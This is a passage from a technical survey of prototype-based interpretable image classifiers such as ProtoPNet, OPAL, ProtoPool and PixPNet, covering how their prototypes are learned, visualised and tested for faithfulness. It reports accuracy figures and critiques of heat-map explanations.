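where $I_K$ is the identity matrix. Every prototype then has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, so the squared distance between any two is always 2. The set of all matrices with this property is called the *Stiefel manifold*. An ordinary gradient step would leave it, so after each step the algorithm restores the lengths and angles.

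AMP also replaces ProtoPNet's distance with a squared projection. If $f_{h,w}$ is the latent patch at position $(h,w)$, the score for class $c$ is

$$v_c = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_{c,k}\,\max_{h,w}\,(u_{c,k}^{\top}f_{h,w})^2,$$

where $u_{c,k}$ is a prototype and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is a learned weight that can't be negative. A penalty reduces each $\sigma_{c,k}$ by a fixed amount at every step and stops at exactly zero, which switches off prototypes that contribute too little. Training starts with ten per class, but most bird images end up activating three and most car images four.

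AMP classifies birds with 88.4% accuracy using a ResNet-50 encoder, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet and 86.6% for the best earlier prototype network in the comparison. Without the right-angle constraint, its accuracy falls to 85.2%. Its consistency score, which measures whether a prototype marks the same body part from one photograph to the next, falls from 76.8 to 65.0. Jia and colleagues found that removing any other component made less difference. Participants in their 50-person study also rated AMP higher than ProtoPNet for showing distinct regions.

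Orthogonal prototypes can still point to the same part of a photograph, such as the head, because one latent patch can have a large projection onto several of them at once. AMP therefore adds two more penalties, one that concentrates each prototype's response in a small area and one that discourages overlap between these areas. Both are soft penalties, the kind Jia and colleagues consider too weak to keep the vectors themselves apart.

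AMP's prototypes also no longer match patches of training photographs exactly. Real latent patches are not generally at right angles to one another, so projecting the prototypes onto them would break the constraint. The network instead displays the training patch that responds most strongly to each prototype. Because the response is squared, a patch pointing directly away from a prototype scores as high as one pointing in the same direction. In principle, the two pictures in an explanation could therefore come from opposite latent vectors.

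### Fixing the prototypes in advance

*OPAL* attributes much of the difficulty of training these networks to a "moving target", because the encoder keeps changing the latent space while the prototypes are being learned. OPAL instead keeps the prototypes fixed. It assigns each species five coordinate axes of its own as prototypes, which are at right angles by definition, and trains the encoder to produce high values on the correct species' axes. This needs only one stage of training with cross-entropy, without a cluster cost, separation cost or projection.

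The class score depends on the distance between the image's latent vector and an *anchor*, a vector with equal components along the species' five axes. This favours images whose latent vectors have components along all five. A vector of the same length that lies along just one of the axes has a similarity to the anchor of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 45%, of the maximum.

Even right angles between the prototypes do not prevent collapse, where several prototypes fall on the same position in the photograph. OPAL's supplement measures collapse on a scale from 0%, when the five prototypes fall on five different positions, to 100%, when they all fall on one. With right angles alone, the result ranges from 72% to 94% across five datasets. For birds it is 77%, which means the five prototypes cover an average of about 1.9 positions.

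OPAL corrects this by applying softmax across all the prototypes at each position, so that one prototype's score there can rise only if others fall. Collapse drops to between 0.1% and 4.9%. This is good evidence that making prototypes compete for positions does more to spread them over an image than keeping them at right angles to each other. However, the measure counts grid positions, and two neighbouring positions may both show the same head.

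### Sharing prototypes between species

Collapse wastes prototypes within a species, while ProtoPNet's separation cost creates duplicates across species. If two sparrows have similar eyes, each needs its own eye prototype, and training pushes the two apart in latent space even though they show the same thing. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, merge such duplicates after training. They can't find them by distance, so they compare how strongly two prototypes $p$ and $\tilde p$ respond to every training image $x$:

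$$\text{similarity}(p,\tilde p) = \frac{1}{\sum_x \big(g(x,p)-g(x,\tilde p)\big)^2},$$

where $g$ is the prototype activation. The algorithm deletes one prototype from each of the most similar pairs, gives its weights to the other, refits the last layer and repeats. One merger combined 18 prototypes from 17 species, all of which showed a belly brighter than the wings. The formula ignores where in the image each prototype responds, though, so it could also merge two different features that usually appear together.

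With a ResNet-34 encoder, ProtoPShare merged 2,000 prototypes into 400 and correctly identified 74.7% of the birds. A ProtoPNet trained with 400 prototypes from the start reached 72.6%, so starting with more and merging them helped. The full ProtoPNet, with all 2,000 prototypes, is still more accurate, at about 79%.

ProtoPool learns during training which species share which prototypes. All 200 species draw on a common pool of 202 prototypes, and each species has ten slots to fill from it. A slot starts with a nearly equal probability for every prototype, and training gradually concentrates the probability on one. A penalty makes two slots of the same species less likely to end up with the same prototype. Without it, accuracy on birds falls from 85.5% to 82.4%. But the penalty applies only to how prototypes are assigned to slots, so two prototypes in the pool could still become near-copies.

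With ResNet-34, Rymarczyk and colleagues report 80.3% accuracy for ProtoPool, slightly higher than ProtoPNet's, using about an eighth as many prototypes. Projection still works, but a prototype's new value can come from any species that uses it. The explanation for one warbler species may therefore show a photograph of another to illustrate a shared prototype for yellow feathers.

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) also shares prototypes, but solves the moving-target problem by freezing the encoder. The first stage, which doesn't use the species labels, assigns each latent patch to the most similar vector in a shared list, the *codebook*, and moves that vector closer to the patches assigned to it. The second stage learns non-negative weights from these vectors to the species. Freezing the encoder cuts the time for each pass through the training data from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds.

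The codebook vectors settle near the average of their assigned patches, so they are less closely tied to any one photograph than ProtoPNet's prototypes are. Explanations can also be long. When Janusz and colleagues allowed only ten prototypes per species, accuracy on birds fell from 87.8% to 67.2%, and further fine-tuning raised it to 86.1%.

In the main comparison, ProtoQuant identifies 87.6% of the birds, two percentage points more than OPAL with the same type of encoder. But ProtoQuant's baseline without prototypes is also higher than OPAL's, at 88.4%. ProtoQuant therefore scores 0.8 points below its baseline, while OPAL scores 1.4 points above its own.

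## Why can a prototype vector not be read directly?

However a network learns its prototypes, each one is a list of unlabeled numbers. A doctor who sees "age: 63" in a patient's record knows what the number means, but nothing tells a user what the 17th number in a prototype means. The way the network uses these numbers also gives little reason to expect that a user could work out the meaning afterwards, perhaps by finding that the number is high for every bird with a yellow belly.

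### Changing every number without changing a prediction

ProtoPNet uses a prototype only through its squared distances to latent patches, and so do all three terms of the first-stage loss. Any change to the latent space that preserves these distances therefore preserves every activation, every class score and the loss itself. Rotating all the latent patches and prototypes together is one such change. If $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then

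$$\lVert Qz-Qp\rVert^2=(z-p)^{\top}Q^{\top}Q\,(z-p)=\lVert z-p\rVert^2,$$

because $Q^{\top}Q$ is the identity matrix. The table shows this for a toy latent space with only two numbers per vector, again with $\varepsilon$ at 0.0001.

| Version | Latent patch | Prototype | Squared distance | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.05 | 3.04 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.495, 0.778) | (0.283, 0.849) | 0.05 | 3.04 |
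| First number subtracted from 1, then order swapped | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.05 | 3.04 |

Even if the 17th number in a prototype vector tracked yellow bellies, a rotation of the latent space could spread that information over a hundred other numbers without changing any prediction, so training does not favor the readable version.

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network on handwritten digits several times from different random starts. The distances between the encoded digits were about the same each time, but the coordinates differed. They also compared two published sets of word vectors. Across about 20,000 shared words, the two vectors for the same word had an average cosine similarity of 0.01, as expected for unrelated vectors. When they instead described each word by its similarities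 to 300 reference words, the average rose to 0.86. A prototype layer does much the same thing when it replaces a latent patch with a list of similarities to known examples. Each similarity is identified by its prototype, but the numbers in the prototype's vector still have no labels.

The rotation argument needs a correction for ProtoPNet. Its latent numbers all lie between 0 and 1, because the encoder ends with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. The latent vectors therefore lie inside a cube with 128 or more dimensions, and most rotations would push some of them out of it. Only two kinds of change remain exactly free:

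- The network can reorder the latent numbers. As *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) shows, the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary as long as their weights move with them.
- It can flip a number from $z$ to $1-z$. Since $\sigma(-x)=1-\sigma(x)$, the encoder only has to reverse the signs of the weights that produce that number. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes the same kind of flip for the tanh function, a close relative of the sigmoid.

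The signs and order of 128 latent numbers can be chosen in $2^{128}\times 128!$ ways, so about $10^{254}$ versions of the same network make identical predictions.

These changes are more limited than rotations. They only reorder the numbers in a vector and reverse some of their scales. With the sigmoid, each number in a ProtoPNet vector could therefore still measure one thing. But the loss does not reward this, and nothing labels the numbers, so a user would have to establish separately what each one measures.

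### Where the transparent part begins

A user can check every step from the prototype layer onwards, because these steps are distances, a logarithm, a maximum and a weighted sum. But the encoder, which comes before that layer, determines what counts as similar. If it places a sparrow's wing close to a prototype that came from a twig, the later steps will still run correctly and produce a high similarity score.

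Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, compare these networks with an older kind that has no encoder. The older networks are interpretable because their prototypes are themselves inputs (or easy to convert into inputs), people can follow their distance formula, and they predict the class of the nearest prototype. Adding an encoder removes the first two advantages. Nobody can say why the encoder puts two images close together, so Saralajew and colleagues call it "misleading" to describe the result as interpretable. They consider it "partially interpretable" at best, and only if the final layer is well designed, which they doubt is always the case. In a PIP-Net trained on birds, the average weight was 14.1 for blue jays and 8.7 for green jays, so the same similarity counted for much more towards one species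 than the other.

Going back to the older design, with prototypes made of pixels, would make the network much larger. Each prototype would need about 150,000 numbers, so one for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet would take 150 million. ResNet-50, a common encoder, has 26 million parameters in total. The older design also compares raw pixels, which works poorly on photographs.

Le and colleagues likewise write that a prototype's meaning is "not necessarily observable". A network therefore needs a stand-in for the vector that users can look at. The two main kinds are an image produced by a decoder and a patch from a real training image.

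### Drawing the prototype with a decoder

Li and colleagues built their network around an *autoencoder*, in which an encoder network compresses an input and a decoder network approximately reconstructs it. Their encoder uses four convolutional layers to reduce a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit to a vector of 40 numbers, and their decoder uses four layers to reverse these steps. The 15 prototypes are also vectors of 40 numbers, so the decoder can turn each into a picture of a digit.

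The whole system trains at once on a loss with four terms:

$$E+\lambda R+\lambda_1R_1+\lambda_2R_2.$$

$E$ is the cross-entropy. With $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the decoder, $n$ training images $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $p_j$, the other three are

$$R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert g(f(x_i))-x_i\rVert^2,$$

$$R_1=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\min_i\lVert p_j-f(x_i)\rVert^2,\qquad R_2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\min_j\lVert f(x_i)-p_j\rVert^2.$$

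The term $R$ is low when the decoder reconstructs the training images well. $R_1$ pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training image, and $R_2$ pulls every encoded image towards at least one prototype. Li and colleagues gave all three terms a weight of 0.05.

$R_1$ matters most for making decoded prototypes look like real images. The decoder is trained only on encodings of real images, so it hasn't learned to decode a prototype that lies far from all of those encodings. When Li and colleagues removed $R_1$ from a network trained on pictures of cars, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like cars. When they removed only $R_2$, some prototypes were similar to one another and parts of the data had no prototype.

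The design works well on handwritten digits. Its accuracy is 99.22%, nearly the same as the 99.24% of a network with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. The squared error of a reconstructed training image, summed over its 784 pixels, averages 4.22, or a typical error per pixel of about 7% of the range from black to white. Most of the decoded prototypes are sharp, recognisable digits, and the three 6s differ in their loops and slant.

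The class scores are less intuitive than the pictures. Unlike ProtoPNet, this network adds up weighted distances, so a prototype that supports a class has a large negative weight for it, which lowers the class's score when the image is far from the prototype. For one test image of a 6, the squared distances to the three 6 prototypes were 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41. Their weights for the class 6 are all about −11, so together they lowered its score by about 9 points. The only prototype that looks like a 4 was at a squared distance of at least 0.70 and has a weight of −21.75 for the class 4, so it lowered that class's score by at least 15 points. The network gave the 6 a probability of 99.99%, largely by ruling out the other digits.

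A clear picture of a prototype can still mislead. One prototype looks like a 2, but its weights link it more strongly to 7 (−4.82) and 8 (−4.14) than to 2 (−2.69). Li and colleagues suggest that the three digits share it, since the figure would resemble a 7 without its tail and an 8 if its ends were joined. That is a reasonable guess, but they needed the weights to notice the mismatch.

### Are the explanations "loyal"?

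Li and colleagues describe their explanations as "loyal to what the network actually computes". This is true of the distances and weights, which produce the prediction, but not in the same sense of the pictures. If someone replaced the decoder but kept the trained encoder, prototypes and weights, every prediction would stay the same, while every picture of a prototype could change. The decoder influences the encoder during training, because the reconstruction term rewards vectors that retain visible detail, but it plays no part in classifying an image once training ends.

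The claim also covers only the second half of the calculation. A user can see that a digit lies 0.15 from a prototype of a 6, but not which strokes made the distance 0.15 rather than 0.5. Li and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they write that the network lets users "partially trace the path of classification".

One can test how well a decoded picture represents its vector. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025) decode each prototype, feed the result back into the network as a new input, and check whether it gets the same class as the inputs assigned to that prototype. Across ten networks trained on one set of heartbeat recordings, the classes matched for between 69% and 100% of the inputs. Monke and colleagues attribute any mismatch to the decoder's errors, but a mismatch can occur even with a perfect decoder in a network like Li and colleagues',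 which adds up the distances to all its prototypes. The sum can select a different class from the one associated with the nearest prototype.

One advantage of a decoder over a photograph is that it can leave things out. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise the angle from which a picture shows a car. All 11 decoded prototypes had the same "average" colour, and they concluded that the network had learned to treat colour as irrelevant to the task. That fits the task, but a decoder that reproduced all colours badly would have given the same pictures, so the inference depends on how well the decoder reproduces the colours of real cars.

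Chen and colleagues report that the earlier network's decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. The reconstruction term is probably part of the reason. If a vector leaves some detail undetermined, the picture with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the images that fit. Averaging several similar 6s still produces a 6, but averaging bird photographs, in which feathers, branches and light all vary, produces a blur. Chen and colleagues add that dropping the decoder made their network easier to train and more accurate.

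### Showing a real patch

ProtoPNet avoids the blur by projection, which lets it display a piece of a real training photograph. The picture's link to the vector is exact, because running the same photograph through the encoder gives back the prototype. Chen and colleagues write that the patch "naturally and faithfully" becomes the prototype's visualisation.

The encoder turns each photograph into one set of vectors, but many different photographs can produce the same vector. *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (Carmichael, Redgrave et al., 2024) describes this as the weakness of projection. If an encoder ignored hue entirely, for example, a red bird and a green bird of the same shape would get the same vector. A prototype displayed as a red bird would then match the green one perfectly, and the user could not anticipate this. More generally, *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) points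 out that two inputs with similar latent vectors need not share any feature that a person can see.

A patch also shows several features at once, without indicating which one the prototype represents. Carmichael and colleagues ask whether a blue jay prototype represents the bird's blue colour, its distinctive shape or the texture of its feathers, all of which appear in the photograph. A verbal explanation such as "it has a blue crest" would at least specify a feature.

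Some later networks display five to ten of the closest training patches for each prototype, so that the user can look for what they have in common. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, object that this does not solve the problem, because every patch still combines several features. If the patches are ten blue jay heads, all of them are blue and crested, and the user cannot tell which feature the prototype matches. The extra patches help only when some show one feature without the other, such as a grey bird with a crest. Pach and colleagues also cite evidence that neural networks tend to rely on texture and colour, whereas people tend to rely on shape, so a user who guesses which feature matters will often guess wrong.

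When a prototype's meaning is unclear, users can interpret it to fit what they already believe. Elhadri and colleagues warn of this confirmation bias and give the example of a ProtoPNet that distinguishes cheaper from more expensive neighbourhoods. Its patches are large enough to include several elements, so someone who believes that trees raise house prices could take any patch containing a tree as confirmation.

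### Altering one feature at a time

If the picture does not show which feature matters, one can change a feature and see whether the similarity drops. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, did this with a ProtoPNet that identified 78.3% of the cropped bird photographs correctly. They made five altered copies of each image:

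| Feature | Alteration |
|---|---|
| Hue | Shift all the colours, so that a blue bird becomes purple |
| Saturation | Blend the image with a grey version of itself |
| Contrast | Blend it with a uniform grey |
| Shape | Warp it along a wave, horizontally and vertically |
| Texture | Smooth away fine detail with a noise filter |

For feature $i$, prototype $j$ and image $k$, the importance of the feature is the drop in similarity at the same position in the image,

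$$\phi^{\,i,j,k}=g_{j,k}-\hat g_{i,j,k},$$

where $g$ is the similarity for the original image and $\hat g$ the similarity for the altered one. This explains a single match. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the drops over all the training images, and give more weight to images that match the prototype well:

$$\Phi^{\,i,j}=\frac{\sum_k\phi^{\,i,j,k}\,g_{j,k}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}}.$$

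The weighting keeps images that lack the feature from diluting the result. Suppose a prototype for feet has a similarity of 4.0 to one photograph, and changing the hue lowers it to 2.5. In a second photograph, grass hides the feet, and the similarity is 0.2 before and after the change. The plain average of the two drops is 0.75, but weighting each drop by the original similarity gives (4.0 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 0) / 4.2, or about 1.43.

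One prototype shows a pair of red, webbed feet. It stands for red feet, webbed or not, although a person would probably take it to mean "webbed feet" and expect it to match other swimming birds. Nauta and colleagues found that hue had high importance for this prototype and shape had low importance, and the photographs of other species that matched it best confirmed this. The best matches for another prototype, which appears to show a red eye, shared a pattern of dark and light stripes around the eye. Hue mattered little, and some of the matching birds had dark eyes. A third prototype, from a spotted catbird, a green bird with a speckled pattern, matched a patch of quite different colour because of texture, contrast and shape.

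The test can also distinguish prototypes that look the same to a person. Several prototypes for the white pelican were nearly identical, but for one test photograph, the first responded mainly to shape and contrast, two others to hue, and another to texture. Across all 2,000 prototypes, the importance of hue varied most, while saturation and contrast usually had a moderate effect.

These cases are persuasive because the matching photographs provide a second source of evidence. The statistical check is less persuasive. Nauta and colleagues computed the importance scores separately from the training and test images, and used a Welch t-test to argue that the two sets of scores do not differ significantly. But the p-values they report are extremely small, which is evidence that the averages do differ. With 2,000 prototypes, even a trivial difference could produce a small p-value, so the size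 of the difference would have been more informative.

Comparing features also takes some care, because there is no obvious way to decide how large a change of hue equals a given change of texture. Nauta and colleagues set the strength of each alteration so that all five moved the latent vectors by the same average amount. If an encoder hardly reacts to contrast, this method gives it a larger change in contrast. The scores therefore show which prototypes depend on hue better than they show whether the network as a whole relies more on hue or on contrast. The alterations also overlap, since a filter that removes texture can blur an outline. Because the method tests each feature alone, a prototype that needs either the right colour or the right shape could score low on both.

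The importance scores are themselves a post hoc explanation, since ProtoPNet does not use them to classify images. But they come from the original network's responses to altered images, not from a simpler model fitted to imitate it. Each photograph has 10,000 scores, five for each prototype, so in practice a user would look up only those for the strongest matches.

Pach and colleagues also object that a statement like "colour is important" doesn't specify which colour. The user can tell from the photograph in the case of the red feet, but has to guess when a patch contains a yellow throat, a black mask and some green leaves.

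## Does the highlighted region show what the network compared?

Guessing which feature of a patch matters only helps if the highlighted patch is the one the network compared. ProtoPNet marks the patch with a heat map and a box, but it uses neither to classify the photograph. In *ProtoMask*, Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025) therefore count these pictures as post hoc explanations, even though the similarity scores beside them are part of the classification.

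### How ProtoPNet draws its box

To draw the heat map for a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, interpolating smoothly between grid positions. They then draw the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel in the top 5% of values. They do this for both the new photograph and the training photograph that supplied the prototype.

The top 5% of pixels is about 2,500 pixels, or a square 50 pixels wide if they are all together. The cut-off is relative, so even a poor match gets a box. If two distant positions match the prototype about equally well, the box covers both and everything between them, although only the better match counts towards the class score. ProtoTree, a related network that classifies images with a decision tree and checks for one prototype at each fork, avoids this by keeping only the best position before enlarging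 the grid.

In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues object that the smooth heat map suggests a separate estimate for every pixel, when there are only 49 values behind it. Their main objection is that pixels far outside the box can change the score, because each latent patch has a large receptive field. On average, a patch can depend on 52.5% of the photograph with a VGG-16 encoder, 70.4% with VGG-19 and 100% with most of the other encoders in use. The VGG-16 figure is lower than the field's 212-pixel width suggests because, at the edges of the grid, much of the field falls outside the photograph.

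Carmichael and colleagues also point out that enlarging the grid relies on each position still corresponding to the same place in the photograph. If some layer swapped the grid's rows and columns, every activation would stay the same but the box would move. Ordinary convolutional encoders do not do this. Their receptive fields stay roughly centred on the matching part of the photograph, and pixels near the centre matter most, so the box may still be a fair guide, but its accuracy has to be measured.

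### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha and colleagues tested this on every bird photograph in the test set. For each one, they found the prototype with the highest activation, drew its box, and searched for changes to the pixels outside the box that would lower that activation the most. The search, called *projected gradient descent*, took 40 small steps in the direction that lowered the activation fastest, while limiting the total change. Their box contained the top 10% of values instead of the 5% that Chen and colleagues used, so fewer pixels could be changed.

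Let $x$ be the original photograph and $\bar x$ the altered one. Let $b$ be the box, $g$ the prototype's activation, and $r$ the number of prototypes from other classes with a higher activation. The benchmark averages three measures over the photographs:

- **Location change** is $1-\dfrac{|b(x)\cap b(\bar x)|}{|b(x)\cup b(\bar x)|}$. It is 0 if the box stays where it was and 1 if the old and new boxes do not overlap.
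- **Activation change** is $\dfrac{g(x)-g(\bar x)}{g(x)}$, the fraction of the activation that disappears.
- **Rank change** is $r(\bar x)-r(x)$, the number of places by which the prototype drops behind those of other classes.

If the box contained everything that mattered, all three would be zero. The table gives results with a ResNet-34 encoder. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary training, and the second is for the best version of a masking-based training method that Sacha and colleagues designed to reduce the problem.

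| Network | Location change (%) | Activation change (%) | Rank change | Accuracy on altered photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0 → 8.5 | 23.7 → 1.7 | 13.5 → 1.6 | 68.2 → 74.0 |
| TesNet | 16.0 → 9.0 | 3.4 → 0.1 | 2.9 → 0.4 | 75.8 → 81.5 |
| ProtoPool | 31.8 → 30.0 | 11.2 → 8.4 | 4.5 → 4.1 | 76.0 → 77.4 |
| ProtoTree | 27.7 → 20.7 | 6.5 → 1.7 | 12.7 → 6.2 | 70.4 → 78.0 |

When an image is changed only outside the highlighted box, a ProtoPNet with ordinary training loses nearly a quarter of its top activation. If the activation starts at 4.61, this loss means the squared distance to the prototype triples, from 0.01 to about 0.03. The same changes lower the network's accuracy from 76.4% to 68.2%.

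The benchmark is less reliable for comparing networks. ProtoTree converts a squared distance $d^2$ into a similarity of $e^{-d^2}$, so the same tripling would lower its similarity by only 2%. Rank change depends on how many prototypes a network has, and ProtoPNet has about ten times as many as ProtoPool. Only location change is on a common scale, and ProtoPool does worst on it and TesNet best. Sacha and colleagues removed the loss terms specific to TesNet and found it about as robust as before. They attribute its robustness to its similarity function, which projects a latent patch onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance.

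The activation change also depends on the encoder. For ProtoPNet, it is 7.0% with VGG-16, less than a third of the figure with ResNet-34, which has a wider receptive field.

These are worst-case changes, found by a search that uses the network's gradients, and an ordinary photograph is unlikely to contain them. They show that the score depends on pixels outside the box, but not how much those pixels usually contribute.

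### Training with masks

The training method has two parts. In the first, the network processes each photograph twice, once whole and once with everything blacked out except the region that a randomly chosen prototype of the correct class marks. The difference between that prototype's two similarity maps is added to the loss as a penalty. The second part, *masking augmentation*, fills one to six random rectangles with grey or noise in half of the training photographs, which teaches the network not to rely on any one area.

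On photographs of birds, masking augmentation accounts for most of the improvement. Used alone, it cuts ProtoPNet's activation change from 23.7% to 5.0% and raises accuracy on unaltered photographs from 76.4% to 78.6%. It adds little to the training time, whereas the penalty adds about 40%. On photographs of cars, however, masking augmentation alone has almost no effect on ProtoPNet's activation change, leaving it at 28.3%, and adding the penalty at full strength lowers it to 1.3%. But a strong penalty reduces ProtoTree's accuracy on birds from 82.5% to 72.4%, and Sacha and colleagues use a weaker one for that network.

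ProtoPool hardly improves under any setting. For the other models, the training makes the box a better summary of what affects the score, at least for changes of the size tested. The training does not shrink the theoretical receptive field.

### Tracing a score back to pixels

Another approach leaves the network as it is and draws a better picture. Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, developed *prototypical relevance propagation* (PRP), which sends a prototype's activation backwards through the encoder to the pixels:

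1. All of the activation goes to the grid position with the best match. The other 48 positions get nothing.
2. PRP divides that amount among the numbers in the latent patch. Number $c$ receives a share proportional to $1/(d_c+\varepsilon)$, where $d_c$ is its squared difference from the same number in the prototype. The numbers that agree most closely receive the most.
3. Each unit in the encoder passes its share back to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit holds a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. This continues down to the pixels.

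PRP's map depends on the encoder's actual weights, which enlargement ignores. But the second step requires choosing how to divide ProtoPNet's similarity among the latent numbers, and there is no single correct way to do this because the similarity is a logarithm of the whole distance. PRP is also a post hoc method.

Gautam and colleagues studied a ProtoPNet with a known flaw. They put a small yellow square, like a sticky note, on every stop sign in a set of training photographs. The trained network recognised 100% of stop signs with the square and 6.5% of those without it, so it had plainly learned to rely on the square. Yet none of the enlarged heat maps for its ten stop-sign prototypes clearly marked the square, and only two seemed to touch it.

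Removing those two prototypes was not enough to end the network's reliance on the square. Recognition of signs with the square fell to 21.6%, but it rose to 88.8% after Gautam and colleagues refitted the last layer, while recognition of clean signs stayed at 38.2%. The eight remaining prototypes must also have carried information about the square. In a second network, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, PRP maps marked the square for all ten prototypes, though more strongly for some than for others. The enlarged heat maps of the same network mostly highlighted areas beside the square.

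### When the box suggests a bias that is not there

An imprecise box can also make a sound network look flawed. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, compared enlargement with PRP and SmoothGrads. SmoothGrads measures how strongly each pixel affects the activation, averaged over ten noisy copies of the photograph. For each method, they blacked out the pixels it ranked highest, up to 2% of the image, and recorded how much of the similarity remained. If the method has found the right pixels, little similarity should remain.

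*Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) added random pixel deletion as a baseline. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, an average of 99% of the similarity remained after random deletion and 98% after deletion guided by enlargement, so the standard method was barely better than chance. With SmoothGrads 91% remained, and with PRP 78%. The methods differed less for ProtoPNet, where 39% remained with enlargement and 31% with PRP. That network used photographs cropped to the bird, so a highlighted region is likely to fall on the bird whichever method is used.

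They then checked the highlighted patches against outlines of the birds, and counted a patch as background if less than 5% of it overlapped the bird. The table gives the percentage of prototypes that counted as background, followed by the same percentage for the matching patches in test photographs.

| Network | Enlargement | SmoothGrads | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4 / 51.9 | 8.7 / 14.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
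| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1 / 8.8 | 0.9 / 6.1 | 1.4 / 8.0 |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4 / 23.3 | 11.3 / 19.9 | 10.0 / 16.6 |

In the enlarged maps, a third of ProtoTree's prototypes and half of its matches in new photographs appear to show branches, sky or leaves. Under PRP, only one prototype does. Xu-Darme and colleagues conclude that enlargement creates a "false sense of bias".

That is right, but the 5% threshold is lenient, since a patch that is 90% branch and 10% bird counts as relevant. The result refutes the claim that ProtoTree ignores the bird in half of its matches, but it doesn't show how much the branches contribute. PRP, the better method, still places 10.0% of ProtoPNet's prototypes on the background when ProtoPNet uses VGG-19.

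PRP's accuracy is also disputed. Carmichael and colleagues ran a test in the opposite direction, starting from random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels in order of claimed importance until the original similarity returned. With a shortened ResNet-18 encoder, this took 25.4% of the pixels using PRP's ranking and 96.8% using enlargement's. With a shortened ResNet-50, it took 100% using PRP's and 97.8% using enlargement's. PRP therefore does better than enlargement in most of these comparisons, but not all.

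A box on a branch is therefore not enough to show that a prototype network relies on the background. Altering the background and measuring the change in the score is a more direct test, and as the stop signs show, it can also reveal a dependence that the boxes don't show.

The deletion tests also give a rough estimate of how much of the image affects the similarity score. For ProtoPNet with ResNet-50, blacking out the top 2% of pixels by PRP score was enough, on average, to remove 80% of the similarity. For ProtoTree and for ProtoPNet with VGG-19, it took about 7%. Both areas are far smaller than the theoretical receptive fields. But blacking out pixels also makes a photograph unlike the training data, which could account for part of the drop.

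### Limiting the receptive field

PixPNet, proposed by Carmichael and colleagues, displays the correct region by design. It takes latent patches from an earlier layer of the encoder, where each patch depends on a smaller area of the image, and displays exactly that area. Pixels outside the area cannot affect the patch, so there is no need to estimate which part of the image the network used. In a heat map, each pixel's value is the highest similarity among all the latent patches whose receptive fields contain it.

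This costs accuracy, as the results on uncropped bird photographs show:

| Encoder | Average receptive field (% of photograph) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, shortened | 9.7 | 75.3 |
| VGG-16, shortened | 15.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-19, shortened | 22.8 | 77.1 |
| VGG-16 | 52.5 | 79.8 |
| VGG-19 | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| ResNeXt, shortened | 100 | 81.8 |

Carmichael and colleagues write that PixPNet improves interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy" and call it the only network of its kind that truly localises to object parts. No single row of the table supports both claims. The most accurate version has a receptive field that covers the entire photograph. In the version with the smallest field in the table, a patch depends on a square roughly 70 pixels wide, about the size of a bird's head. Its accuracy is 6.5 points lower, though still close to that of Chen and colleagues' best single ProtoPNet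 on full photographs.

The smaller receptive field has another drawback. When Carmichael and colleagues added noise to the photographs, the prototypes with the smallest receptive fields were more likely to switch to a different body part. Even an exact boundary around the highlighted region does not show which feature inside it matters.

### Recent networks and vision transformers

Researchers now widely accept the criticism of enlargement, although the practice survives. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) uses PRP for all its pictures because enlargement assumes the encoder has preserved spatial information. Meinert and colleagues go further and crop the photograph before encoding it. A segmentation model, SAM2, outlines objects and parts, and the encoder separately processes a crop around each one, with 11 crops per bird photograph. No latent patch can then depend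 on anything outside its crop.

The ProtoMask network identifies 73.0% of the birds, compared with 63.5% for a ProtoPNet trained on the same uncropped photographs and 71.8% for PIP-Net. The training procedure was not tuned for each network, so all of these figures are probably low. The crops are rectangles around irregular outlines, so they still include some of the surroundings. ProtoMask's accuracy falls to 60.1% with a different segmentation model.

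The problem is worse in *vision transformers*, which have replaced convolutional encoders in many recent networks. A transformer divides the photograph into small squares and represents each as a vector called a token. In every layer, a mechanism called *self-attention* updates each token with information from all the others, so even after one layer a token can depend on the whole photograph. Training also does not have to keep a token's content close to its original location. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two photographs in which a transformer-based ProtoPNet's heat maps highlight mostly scattered patches of background. Given Xu-Darme and colleagues' results, such maps are only weak evidence that the network ignores the bird, but they are still useless as an explanation.

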